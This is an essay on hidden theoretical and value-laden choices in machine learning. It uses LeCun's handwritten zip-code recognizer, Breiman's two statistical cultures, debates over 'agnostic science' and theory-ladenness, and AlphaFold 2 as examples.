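# Hidden theory choices in the training data and architecture of learned systems

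## What is chosen when a learned system is built

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. To filter junk mail, a programmer can write rules by hand. In machine learning, the programmer instead collects messages that people have already sorted and runs a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers (the parameters) until the program's answers match the sorting. The program with its final parameters is the trained model. Because nobody writes the rules, some philosophers and scientists hold that such models need no theory of what they describe. Others answer that theory is unavoidable because people still choose the examples, the structure that training adjusts and the standard for a good answer. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, review both camps and find that they are often arguing about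 different things.

A small system illustrates the dispute. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a neural network to read digits from American mail. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. The same group at AT&T Bell Laboratories described a related network, with different data and results, in a conference paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues). The figures below are for the first network unless the conference paper is named.

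### From the envelope to the error rate

Le Cun and colleagues framed their 1989 problem as reading single digits that somebody had already separated. In the conference paper, they explain that the task appealed to them because it had practical value and was fairly simple for machine vision, with black or white pixels and only ten categories. Postal Service contractors had already done the very hard task of finding the zip code on each envelope and cutting it into characters. Keeler and Rumelhart instead made separation part of the reading problem. Their network takes unseparated characters, and its activity peaks above each character's position. Leaving separation out of the problem affected the 1989 results. In the conference paper, most of the wrong answers on the test images came from earlier work by people and programs, with about half due to faulty cutting and another quarter to wrong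 labels.

The group used 9,298 digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, training on 7,291 and keeping 2,007 for testing. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that the laboratory's first database was 1,200 digits written by twelve friends of the researchers, each in its own box. Recognizers soon passed 99% accuracy on it, and the group dropped it as too easy. Keeping it would have made careful, cooperative handwriting the normal case. The Buffalo mail is much closer to the real job, but somebody still has to judge whether one city's mail represents the rest well enough, and the Buffalo digits alone cannot settle that. The conference version added 3,349 printed digits in 35 fonts, which widened the job to include type.

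Each digit arrived as an image of roughly 40 by 60 pixels. LeCun and colleagues removed stray marks and shrank the image to fit a 16 by 16 grid, keeping its proportions. This discarded the size of the writing and some fine detail, and they attribute some of the later mistakes to low resolution. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues describe an earlier recognizer from the same laboratory as a mix of classical techniques and neural-net methods. Its designers worked out the first stages of processing by hand and gave the learning network a list of features instead of pixels. Repeating that approach would have meant trusting the designers' ideas about which strokes matter over whatever training might find. The pixel version did slightly better with much less specific knowledge of the problem built in, which is some evidence for the view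 that data can replace theory.

The network had ten output units, one for each digit, and none for "illegible". But the training and test sets contained images that were ambiguous, unclassifiable or mislabelled. For example, a loose vertical piece of a 7 could look exactly like a 1 but be labelled 7. With an eleventh label, the network could have learned when to hand an envelope to a clerk. The group added that ability afterwards with a rule that rejected any image for which the activation levels of the two most active output units were too close. The rule had to reject 12.1% of the test images to reduce the error on the rest to 1%.

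The next choice was the architecture, the fixed structure that determines which functions a network can represent and which of them it learns easily. The group used a convolutional network. Each unit in its first layer receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 64 such units, spread over the image, share one set of 25 weights. Together they form a feature map, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere. Writing $x$ for the pixels, $w$ for the shared weights, $b$ for a unit's own threshold and $f$ for the fixed curve, the unit at position $(i,j)$ computes

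$$y_{ij} = f\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5} w_{mn}\,x_{2i+m,\,2j+n} + b_{ij}\Big).$$

Neighbouring units take input from patches two pixels apart, so the layer loses some information about exact position. Twelve maps of this kind feed twelve more, which feed a layer of 30 units and then the ten outputs. Many connections share weights, so the network's 64,660 connections need only 9,760 free parameters.

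LeCun and colleagues give their reasons openly: people who study vision know that local features are worth detecting, a feature that matters in one part of an image probably matters in another, and its precise location matters less. The obvious alternative is a fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the next layer. The group tried one with 40 hidden units. It misread 8.1% of the test digits against 5.0% for the convolutional network. It also had 10,690 connections, each with its own weight, so the two networks had nearly equal numbers of parameters and the gap is hard to put down to size. (It could owe something to depth, since the fully connected network had one hidden layer and the other had three.)

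Suppose somebody scrambles the 256 pixels of every image in the same way. The fully connected network would learn roughly as well as before, because nothing in its structure marks two pixels as neighbours. The convolutional network would lose its advantage. Choosing a fully connected network therefore means making no assumption about which pixels belong together.

Training also needs a number to lower. The group used the mean squared error. For $N$ images, with target value $t_{nk}$ and actual output $y_{nk}$ for image $n$ and digit $k$,

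$$E = \frac{1}{10N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\left(t_{nk}-y_{nk}\right)^2 .$$

A post office presumably cares more about misread digits than about squared differences. But a count of mistakes changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. Squared error also gives every confusion between digits the same weight, wherever the digit appears in the postal code. A builder could have given extra weight to the first digit, which identifies a group of states in the American system, reasoning that it is worse to send a letter to the wrong end of the country than to the wrong side of town.

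To lower the error, the group used stochastic gradient descent. The procedure shows the network one image, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error on that image, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_n}{\partial w},$$

where $E_n$ is the error on image $n$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (The group used a refinement that adjusts the step for each weight.) After 23 passes through the training set the network had received 167,693 images. The alternative was to average the slope over all 7,291 images before each move, which follows the stated error more exactly. The group preferred speed, and it also reported that the one-at-a-time method finds more robust solutions. So the search procedure affects which solution comes out, even when the error to be lowered stays the same.

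The last choice was the test. The trained network misread 10 of the training digits and 102 of the 2,007 test digits. The test digits came from the same stream of mail, so the 5.0% error rate estimates how the network would do on more mail of that kind. A later competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a harder test, which apparently surprised the entrants. They trained on characters written by paid census workers, but the test characters came from uncooperative high school students. Teams with error rates below 1% on held-out census writing did much worse on the students' writing. Such a test favors a recognizer that still works when the writers change. LeCun and colleagues acknowledge that this situation can arise in practice, but they made the MNIST database by reshuffling the data so that both groups of writers appeared in both the training and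 test sets. One of their reasons was theoretical, since their methods for matching a model's flexibility to its training data assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg also works through this recognizer in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), alongside a list of stages by Justin Biddle, who studied software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Biddle's list starts with the framing of the problem and decisions about data, moves on to design choices about accuracy, explainability, fairness and the form of the output, and ends with deployment. Sterkenburg warns that "algorithm" in such lists can mean either the learning algorithm, which turns data into a model, or the resulting model. He also doubts that the stages can be cleanly separated, because the measure of error, for example, belongs to both the statement of the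 problem and the design of the learning algorithm.

### Why the examples do not settle the answer

More training digits would not remove the need for these choices, because a finite body of data fits many incompatible generalizations, a problem known as underdetermination. Even if every pixel were either black or white, a 16 by 16 grid would allow $2^{256}$ images, or about $10^{77}$. The training set fixes the label of at most 7,291 of them. Each of the others could have any of the ten labels without contradicting the training set, so a rule that reads the training digits perfectly and calls everything else a 3 fits them as well as any rule can.

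A learner therefore needs some further basis for preferring one rule to another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias" in 1980. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (Ting, 2025) quotes the definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from "strict consistency with the observed training instances". The usual term today is inductive bias, and it is not a criticism. Shared weights and a preference for smooth curves are both inductive biases. Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorize, and later mathematical work sharpened this claim.

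Even a system that memorizes its training data depends on a choice by its builder if it has to label new images. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training image and gives a new one the label of the closest stored image, or the majority label among the closest few. The designer has to define "closest", although LeCun and colleagues joke that the method needs "no brain on the part of the designer". A measure that compares images pixel by pixel can place two identical digits far apart if they are slightly out of line. With this measure, the classifier misread 2.4% of the MNIST digits. A measure that discounts small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness reduced the error to 1.1%, but the two runs used images of different sizes, so the change of measure may not account for all of the improvement.

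Builders can put the same knowledge into the data. For LeNet 5, a later convolutional network, the group enlarged the training set with copies of digits that a program had shifted, scaled, rotated and skewed by small random amounts. The group did something similar for a committee of three networks, and there LeCun and colleagues remark that the choice of distortions builds some of their knowledge of character recognition into the training. The belief that a slightly shifted 4 is still a 4 went into the architecture of one system, the distance measure of another and the examples of a third, so someone who looked only at architectures would miss it in the other two.

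Some inductive bias is not deliberately chosen. A fully connected network with about 123,300 weights, trained on 60,000 digits instead of 7,291, misread 1.6% of the MNIST test digits, about the same as a small convolutional network (1.7%). Larger convolutional networks did better, at 1.1% and 0.9%. LeCun and colleagues found it "somewhat of a mystery" that a network with so many parameters relative to its training data did this well. They guessed that gradient descent passes through a phase in which the weights are small and the network behaves like a much simpler one. If they were right, the training procedure favoured simple rules without anyone choosing that bias.

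### What "theory" can mean

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem before there were computers to train. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a report of an experiment already contains theory. A visitor to the laboratory sees a small iron bar swinging, while the physicist is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. In 1958 Norwood Russell Hanson argued that theory shapes perception too. At dawn Tycho Brahe, who believed the earth stood still, sees the sun climb, while Johannes Kepler sees the horizon roll away beneath it. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), tied such differences to training in a scientific tradition. Followers of Aristotle saw a stone on a chain falling with difficulty, where Galileo saw a pendulum. Such observations are theory-laden, which means that prior concepts shape them whether or not anyone states those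 concepts. The label on the broken 7 is also theory-laden, because the ink alone does not determine whether it is a damaged seven or a decent one. The label depends on assumptions about what the writer meant and what the cutting program did.

In arguments about learned systems, though, "theory" covers at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Domain theory is the knowledge, vocabulary and background assumptions of the field in which people use the model. Termine and colleagues use "theory" in this sense and give physics and biology as examples. For the recognizer, it would include facts about numerals, how people write them, and how mail is sorted.

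General assumptions about patterns in data are less tied to any field. Examples are that nearby pixels tend to belong together, that similar inputs should usually get similar answers, and that future examples will resemble past ones. Ting recommends convolutional networks to astronomers for much the same reasons that the postal researchers gave for using them to read handwriting.

The target of 1% error was a judgement of importance, that is, of what matters and how much. A stricter target would misdirect fewer letters but send more envelopes to clerks, and no quantity of handwritten digits can determine how to weigh one against the other. A choice is value-laden if it depends on a judgement of what is good, bad or important, and not only on what is likely to be true. People disagree about how far such judgements affect the technical parts of the work. Sterkenburg points out that many technical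 choices, including squared error, rest partly on convenience, and he leaves open whether convenience is a value in the same sense as fairness.

The line between domain theory and general assumptions depends on which systems are being compared. LeCun and colleagues describe building "geometric knowledge about the task" into the network. Sterkenburg also counts this as domain-specific knowledge, and contrasts it with the general rule that training approximates, which is to pick a model with the least error on the training data from those the architecture allows. Compared with a galaxy classifier, however, the recognizer's geometric assumptions look general. Either description is acceptable, as long as anyone who calls a system "theory-free" says which theory is missing. A builder who knows nothing about handwriting can train a good digit reader, which is a real discovery about domain theory,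 but this does not show that the builder assumed nothing about images or made no trade-offs.

### Viewpoint and aim

People who call a learned system neutral may mean that it has no viewpoint or that it has no aim, and they often switch between the two claims without noticing. A system has a viewpoint if it sorts its input using a particular set of distinctions and expectations. It has an aim if its behaviour is directed at some outcome. A street map has a viewpoint, because its maker chose to show roads and leave out soil types, but it has no aim. A thermostat has the aim of holding a room at 20 degrees and very little viewpoint, since it represents the room as a single number.

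The digit recognizer is more like the map. Without the rejection rule, it returns a digit even for a coffee stain, because its outputs can express only the ten digits. But it pursues nothing. Its training objective was squared error, which the training procedure lowered. The weights stayed fixed once training ended, and the finished network neither computes that error nor acts to reduce it. Proving that the recognizer has no aim would not change its ten categories, so "it only predicts, it doesn't want anything" is a poor argument that a system is impartial, even when the premise is true. Nor does a slanted set of categories show that a system has an aim. The question of aims is much harder for systems that plan and act over many steps, since training may leave behind something that steers towards outcomes.

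The postal digits example raises three questions about learned systems in general. Do builders' choices encode assumptions about what a system's subject is like and what matters in it? Can builders avoid those choices by using more data, more general architectures or automated selection procedures? Given the answers, is a learned system neutral in any of the senses people claim?

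## The view that learning from data needs no theory

Termine and colleagues trace the idea that data can replace theory to a dispute among statisticians. In the late 1970s Leo Breiman, who had left academic probability theory to work as a consultant, told a friend, a prominent statistician, about decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-no questions. The friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?" In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued that statisticians were far too concerned with that question.

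### Prediction without a model of nature

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture begin by assuming a formula for how nature turns the predictors $x$ into the response $y$. A common choice is a weighted sum plus random noise,

$$y = b_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m x_m + \varepsilon .$$

People in the data modelling culture estimate a model's weights $b_m$ from the data and read them as information about the world. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to this culture. People in the algorithmic culture treat the process that generates the data as unknown, look for any function that predicts $y$ well, and judge it by its accuracy on cases they kept out of training.

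He denied that an analyst can usually guess a good formula for a complicated natural process, and he thought the standard checks were too weak to expose a bad guess. He ran a simulation with seven dimensions and controlled amounts of nonlinearity, and the usual tests did not reject a linear formula until the nonlinearity was extreme. He warned that conclusions drawn from a badly chosen formula describe the formula rather than nature.

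Breiman's evidence for the alternative came largely from random forests, which grow many decision trees on randomly varied versions of the data and take the most common answer. One test used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model in medicine, reduced the error to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. The forest also identified two of the 19 variables, either of which alone gave an error of 14.3%. The sample is small, and the gap between the two methods comes to about eight patients. Logistic regression also improved to 15.7% when Breiman gave it just one of those two variables, so part of its error came from the other variables rather than its assumed formula, though he needed the forest to find the useful one.

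The postal digits from the previous section support Breiman's case better. He reports that a random forest misread 6.2% of the same 2,007 test digits, against 5.1% for a neural network "handcrafted to the data". A support vector machine did better than both, at 4.1%. It added products of up to four pixel values as extra inputs and fitted the boundary between classes with the widest margin. Neither the forest nor the support vector machine has any information about which pixels are neighbours. Built-in geometry may help, but these results suggest that a method can read about 95% of these digits correctly without it.

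Breiman's own consulting work fits the strong version less well. In one project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he had to use a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments) to predict whether it contained chlorine. His decision tree reached 95% accuracy, but it used 1,500 yes-no questions designed around the known hallmarks of chlorine. So he was happy to use chemistry, as long as he did not have to write down a formula for the process that produced the data. He also wrote that he was not against data models as such. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, describes him as arguing for more emphasis on prediction, which is a much weaker claim than that theory is no longer needed.

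In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), then editor in chief of the magazine *Wired*, claimed that massive data was making the cycle of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. He denied that science needs models at all, including models of what causes what, and wrote that "Correlation is enough." His example from business was Google, which ranked web pages by their incoming links and translated between languages without "knowing" them. His example from science was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA in bulk from the ocean and the air and discovered thousands of unknown species while knowing almost nothing about how they look or live.

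These were real achievements, but they are poor examples of working without theory. Counting links is a sensible way to rank pages only if people tend to link to pages worth reading. Venter had to assume that a sequence unlike any other in the database comes from a new species, and he needed a database that biologists had already filled and labelled.

### Agnostic science

In *Agnostic Science. Towards a Philosophy of Data Analysis*, Napoletani, Panza and Struppa gave the strong version a more careful form. They use "agnostic science" to mean forecasting and analysis without a structured, general understanding of the phenomenon, and they develop the idea in *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods* (2021). They do not count Google's ranking as agnostic science. They accept that nobody has detailed control over what the ranking algorithm does, but they distinguish this from failing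 to understand the phenomenon.

Their model case is the DNA microarray, a grid of microscopic sites carrying thousands of different short DNA strands. Laboratory workers extract messenger RNA, which reflects the activity of genes, from a patient's tissue. They mark it with a fluorescent substance and drop it on the grid, where each site glows according to how much RNA sticks to it. The readings for patient $i$ form a list of numbers $X_i$. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then searches a large family of functions $F_a$ for the parameters $a$ that minimize the squared error between $F_a(X_i)$ and $Y_i$ across all patients, as in the postal recognizer. If this function also works on patients outside the training set, doctors can use it for diagnosis without knowing which RNA molecules matter or why. Breiman had run a random forest on data of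 this kind, with 4,682 genes and only 81 samples, and reported a low error rate without discarding any genes first.

Napoletani and colleagues deny that the analyst needs to understand beforehand how the variables relate to one another or to the disease, and they point to success in diagnosis. Nardini (2011), writing about the same kind of experiment, adds that the biologists' interests do not enter the pattern-detection algorithm either.

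Napoletani and colleagues look for an explanation in the mathematics, rejecting as unsupported Anderson's view that the data alone deserve the credit. Analysts choose a technique because it puts the data into a workable form, whether or not it suits the phenomenon. Napoletani and colleagues call this "forcing". For instance, an analyst might treat a whole-number variable as if it varied smoothly, just to use calculus. Forcing is still a decision about how to describe the subject, even if the analyst has no opinion on whether the description is true.

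One worry about agnostic science is that large data sets contain patterns by chance. Calude and Longo used Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, to show that a large enough data set contains any correlation one likes. Napoletani and colleagues reply that the sizes in the proof are far beyond those of real data sets, and that a learner of the microarray kind has to match all of its training examples, not just a convenient subset. The point about size is fair, but matching every example is much weaker protection, since useless rules can do that too. Testing on new cases exposes these rules, but a good test result is a guide to later cases only if they resemble the ones in the test.

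Andrews (2025) quotes Srećković, Berber and Filipović (2022) in *The Immortal Science of ML* in order to disagree with them. According to Andrews, they hold that traditional statistical models represent causal mechanisms, whereas machine learning models rest on data "instead of theoretical assumptions about the target system". They call machine learning "theory-agnostic" because its users assume nothing in advance about the mechanism behind the phenomenon. They credit it with success in predicting new observations, but think it sacrifices explanation to achieve this. However, assuming nothing about the mechanism is a fairly easy standard to meet, and even the postal recognizer meets it despite its built-in assumptions about images.

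### Building without theory, using with it

Termine and colleagues defend a more modest claim. They agree with most philosophers that scientists need domain theory to use a learned model, because they have to interpret the model in the categories of their field. But the 2025 version of their paper claims that every proper step of building the model is theory-indifferent, meaning that carrying it out requires no reference to the theory of the field. An earlier version claimed only that building can be "relatively independent" of domain theory.

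They explain the difference with the SIR model of epidemics. It divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infected ($I$) and the removed ($R$), who have recovered or died and can neither catch nor pass on the disease. In a common form, its equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I .$$

Here $\beta$ sets how fast infection spreads and $\gamma$ how fast infected people recover or die. The product $SI$ represents infection through contact between susceptible and infected people who mix freely. No term leads out of $R$, so immunity lasts in this model. These ideas come from immunology and epidemiology, and researchers need data only to estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Termine and colleagues note that theory guides even those measurements. Some results also follow from the equations without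 any case data. For example, infections grow only while $S/N$ is above $\gamma/\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day the epidemic starts to shrink once fewer than a third of people are still susceptible.

Somebody who wanted to forecast infections with a neural network could skip all of this. The builder would first choose the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the type of network and the curve each unit applies. Training would then look for weights

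$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_w$ is the network, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. Gradient descent needs only the slope of this quantity, and it works the same way whether $y_i$ is a number of flu cases or the price of electricity. No weight has to stand for a recovery rate. Builders usually pick the hyperparameters by hand at first and then tune them by checking which values predict best on held-out data. Programs increasingly make the first choice as well.

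Termine and colleagues think this makes models unusually easy to move between fields. They imagine an engineer who has trained a convolutional network to spot signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain images and then needs to find arthritis in knee images. The engineer retrains the same network on the new images, perhaps adjusting a few settings, without learning any anatomy. By contrast, before Aliano and colleagues could apply the SIR equations to financial firms, they had to assume that financial risk spreads much as an infection does, and judging that assumption takes an expert in finance.

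The engineer is hypothetical, but Termine and colleagues also describe a real trend in psychiatric brain imaging. With older methods, researchers chose features such as cortical thickness because they knew these mattered for certain disorders. Convolutional networks learn their own features from the pixels. The claim is only that domain theory is unnecessary, so cases in which builders do use it, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, do not refute it. Termine and colleagues want philosophers to ask whether builders ought to use theory, rather than whether theory is inevitable. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton is sceptical that they should.

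They do not claim that the finished model is free of theory. A model is "theory-infected" when domain theory has entered one of its components without being used to build the model. The theory usually enters through the data. Biologists search databases for particular phenomena, so curators sort the entries under biologists' terms. A network trained on those entries inherits that classification, even if its builder has never heard of the terms.

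### Data that other people prepared

This argument depends heavily on excluding data preparation from "building" a model. Termine and colleagues give two reasons for the exclusion. First, data specialists usually prepare the data sets separately from the engineers who train the models, and one data set can serve many models (dSprites, a standard set of images, has featured in more than 150 publications). Second, they argue that the theory used in curating the data plays no role in setting the hyperparameters or learning the weights, and they call this infection by theory "asymptomatic".

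The division of labour is real, but it only concerns who does which task. If one person both sorted the scans and trained the network, the network would be the same, so its dependence on psychiatry should not change with how the work is divided.

The claim about the weights describes the training procedure correctly but is misleading about the result. Gradient descent uses no information about where $y_i$ came from, but $y_i$ is in the formula that it minimizes. If psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder and some patients move from one group to the other, the same scans, network and training program will generally produce different weights and a different classifier. Such effects sometimes show up as errors. Most of the second postal digit reader's mistakes came from faulty cutting and labelling at earlier stages.

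The microarray is an awkward case for agnostic science for the same reason. Its designers put RNA on the grid because they knew that a cell's behaviour depends on its proteins and that messenger RNA levels influence those proteins. Napoletani and colleagues explain this themselves when they introduce the technique. An analyst can ignore biology when fitting $F_a$ largely because biologists had already decided what was worth measuring.

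The remaining claim is that the person who trains the model does not need to know the field. This matters for how universities train scientists, which is one of the reasons Termine and colleagues give for raising the question. But it does not show that the model would be the same if the field's theory had been different.

### Engineering or a theory of sequences?

Termine and colleagues treat the choice of architecture as engineering. Their example is the recurrent network, a design for data that come in order (transformers have since replaced it for most work with text). It reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. If $x_t$ is the item at step $t$ and $h_t$ the summary so far, then

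$$h_t = f\left(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b\right).$$

Termine and colleagues point out that modellers choose this design because it suits sequences, and that they do so whether the sequence records energy prices or brain signals.

But the equation makes assumptions about the data. The weights $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step, so the network updates the summary by the same rule throughout the sequence. The summary has a fixed size, so whatever matters about the past has to fit into it. The order of the items can also affect the result. Any of these assumptions can be a bad fit for a particular subject. For example, a new regulation may change how prices respond to news, and a network given only prices cannot adjust for the change until its effects appear in them.

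Termine and colleagues largely accept this. They write that each algorithm comes "pre-packaged" with assumptions about the data it suits, but argue that these assumptions concern the type of data (images, text, time series) and have little to do with the scientific field. That is a good reply to anyone who says an engineer must know neuroscience to pick a recurrent network. But it also implies that the engineer is relying on claims about the data that could be false. Whether to call these claims "theory" is mostly a matter of wording, as long as nobody then acts as if they weren't there.

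The type of data is not always obvious from the file. Microarray readings, for example, arrive as a list, and a program could feed them to a recurrent network in alphabetical order of gene name. The format would be valid, but the order would mean nothing, and knowing this takes a little biology. That knowledge probably counts as domain theory, which Termine and colleagues define broadly. Their best reply would be that an engineer who knows no biology can try several designs and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. This will often work, but the choice of architecture then depends on the held-out data and on the assumption that later cases will be like them.

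### Assumptions that belong to no field

Even if the modest claim is entirely right, and nobody ever needs domain theory to build an accurate model, it does not follow that builders can do without assumptions. Neither Termine and colleagues nor Napoletani and colleagues draw that conclusion. Termine and colleagues restrict "theory" to domain theory at the outset, but allow that ideas from the mathematics of learning might reasonably count as theory too. Napoletani and colleagues hold that methods with and without theory all depend on inductive inference, the expectation that a rule which fits the known cases will hold for new ones.

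Anderson does need the stronger conclusion, because he wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". In a reply from the same month, also titled *The End of Theory* (2008), a blogger asked where he thought the statistical algorithms came from, and objected that without constraints in the underlying models, the patterns they find "would be mere coincidences". One of Breiman's experiments also counts against Anderson. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions. They had about the same test error, but each gave a different picture of the data, and the starting weights determined which picture a training run produced.

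Even the algorithmic culture openly assumes that the data are independent draws from a single distribution, which may be unknown but does not change. Breiman calls this "the one assumption made in the theory". It is an assumption about the world and can be false, as it was in the NIST competition, where the test characters came from a different group of writers.

Termine and colleagues rely on the same condition. They write that builders can reach optimal performance without domain theory, and explain in a footnote that they mean accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data. The imaginary engineer's knee classifier might score very well by that measure and then do badly at a hospital that uses a different scanner or sees mainly young athletes. Somebody has to judge whether the new patients are similar enough to the old ones, which takes knowledge of knees and scanners.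 Termine and colleagues could say that this judgement is part of using the model rather than building it. But an engineer who wants the test score to indicate how the classifier will do at the next hospital has to make the same judgement earlier, when choosing the test images.

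## The view that theory enters at every stage

Mel Andrews, a philosopher of science, argues that nobody who uses machine learning can avoid judgements like the engineer's choice of test images. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Induction needs background concepts. David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises makes tomorrow's certain, so a generalization needs support from something besides the observations. An observer needs a concept even to count several experiences as instances of the same thing.
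2. Machine learning is a form of induction. It extracts patterns from a training set and extends them to cases outside it.
3. So every inference from machine learning needs theoretical input, whether or not anyone states it.

The second premise is fairly safe. Andrews mentions one dissent, from Buchholz and Raidl, who argue that machine learning combines induction with deduction, but the argument requires only that machine learning use some induction.

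The argument relies mainly on its first premise, which is less specific than it looks. Hume's problem shows that observations have to be supplemented with assumptions, but these don't have to come from the science in question. "Nearby pixels tend to belong together" would be enough. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Andrews cites as mathematical support, have the same limitation. But Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to cover any conceptualization of the phenomenon as well as the knowledge of a field, and on that definition the conclusion follows. It contradicts Anderson but not Termine and colleagues, whose engineer needs concepts but no knowledge of anatomy.

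Andrews could get a stronger conclusion from John Norton's "material theory of induction", which the paper also cites. Norton holds that an induction is always justified by particular facts about its subject, never by a general rule. If he is right, general assumptions about images are never enough by themselves. A reader who doubts Norton can still accept Hume's point without this stronger conclusion.

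Andrews calls the opposing belief, that science should minimize or eliminate theoretical input, the theory-free ideal. This differs from the sensible advice to keep theory from deciding a question in advance. As evidence that scientists hold the ideal, Andrews quotes a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard use of machine learning as a search for patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". Andrews accepts that most working scientists would reject Anderson's version, but thinks the ideal still influences them, partly because funders reward methods that sound new and disruptive.

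### Where theory gets in

Much of the detailed work on data comes from the philosopher Sabina Leonelli. As Andrews reports her view, scientists' concepts, goals and background assumptions always shape their data to some degree. Scientists can't measure everything, so they decide what to record, how often, and at what magnification. Physicists who cool an instrument to reduce thermal noise have already decided to treat the heat as noise. In *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, Pietsch (2015) quotes Leonelli making the same point about genomics. To draw biological conclusions from bulk genomic data, researchers may need theories of how genes switch on and off, and familiarity with the instruments and organisms that produced the data.

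As Andrews summarizes them, Hansen and Quinon hold that theory enters when people formulate the problem, collect, curate and process the data, and select and validate a model. Termine and colleagues would place some of these steps outside "building", but Andrews counts the theory in them regardless of who does the work.

Florian Boge instead distinguishes deep learning from older modelling by its starting point. A computer simulation, he writes, begins with a conceptualization of its target and derives hypothetical data from it, whereas deep learning "begins with a conceptualization of data". In the epidemic example, the SIR equations start from contact and immunity, while the neural network starts from a table of case counts. Boge concludes that deep-learning models are conceptually too poor to give an understanding of mechanisms. Andrews groups him with those who think machine learning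 is theory-free, which seems a little unfair, since he says it begins with a conceptualization, even if only of the data. Andrews's better reply is that numbers have no meaning until somebody connects them to a phenomenon, so a model's connection to the world comes from that of its data.

Pietsch tries to say exactly which theory a data-driven method needs. One of his examples is the classification tree. Suppose a medical researcher wants to know which combinations of genetic and environmental factors go with a disease. At each step the program picks the factor that tells it most about who has the disease. It measures the uncertainty in a group of patients by the entropy

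$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group in class $c$. A group split evenly between sick and healthy has an entropy of 1, and a group of only sick people has an entropy of 0. The program chooses the factor that lowers the average entropy most, splits the patients on it, and repeats the step within each part.

Pietsch treats this as an automated version of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every relevant factor except one and checks whether the outcome changes. The method identifies causes only if the researcher knows which factors might matter, background conditions stay the same across the cases, the categories suit the question, and the cases cover all the combinations that matter. Pietsch calls dependence on such assumptions external theory-ladenness, because they concern the framing of the problem. Internal theory-ladenness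 means making assumptions about how the factors act on one another, as in the SIR equations, which multiply $S$ by $I$. He finds little internal theory-ladenness in classification trees.

His other example is a regression method that fits a separate straight line around each point $x_q$ where somebody wants a prediction, choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_i K\big(d(x_q,x_i)\big)\,\big(y_i - a x_i - b\big)^2 .$$

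The weight $K$ is larger for cases closer to $x_q$. Researchers don't have to assume an overall formula linking $x$ and $y$, and they can often choose $K$ by testing on held-out data. But they still need a distance $d$, which requires a view about which cases are alike.

The distinction is useful, though "external" makes the assumptions sound more detachable than they are. A researcher who records whether patients smoke but not the phase of the moon is relying on a belief about what causes the disease. Pietsch concedes that researchers usually don't have all of this knowledge. He thinks that more variables and more cases make the right answer more likely, although extra variables also bring more accidental correlations.

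### AlphaFold 2 and its assumptions

Andrews's example of theory used openly and well is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) appeared, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins, while databases held billions of sequences. In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020 on newly solved structures, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

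AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, a table with a row for each related protein and a column for each position in the chain. Using this table assumes that proteins with a common ancestor keep roughly the same shape while their sequences drift apart. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often survives only alongside a matching change at the other, so their columns vary together. AlphaFold depends heavily on this evidence, and its accuracy falls substantially when the typical position has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Removing two large sequence databases, which include many sequences from environmental samples, lowered the mean score on the CASP14 proteins by 6.1 points out of 100, though removing either one alone lowered it by less than a point.

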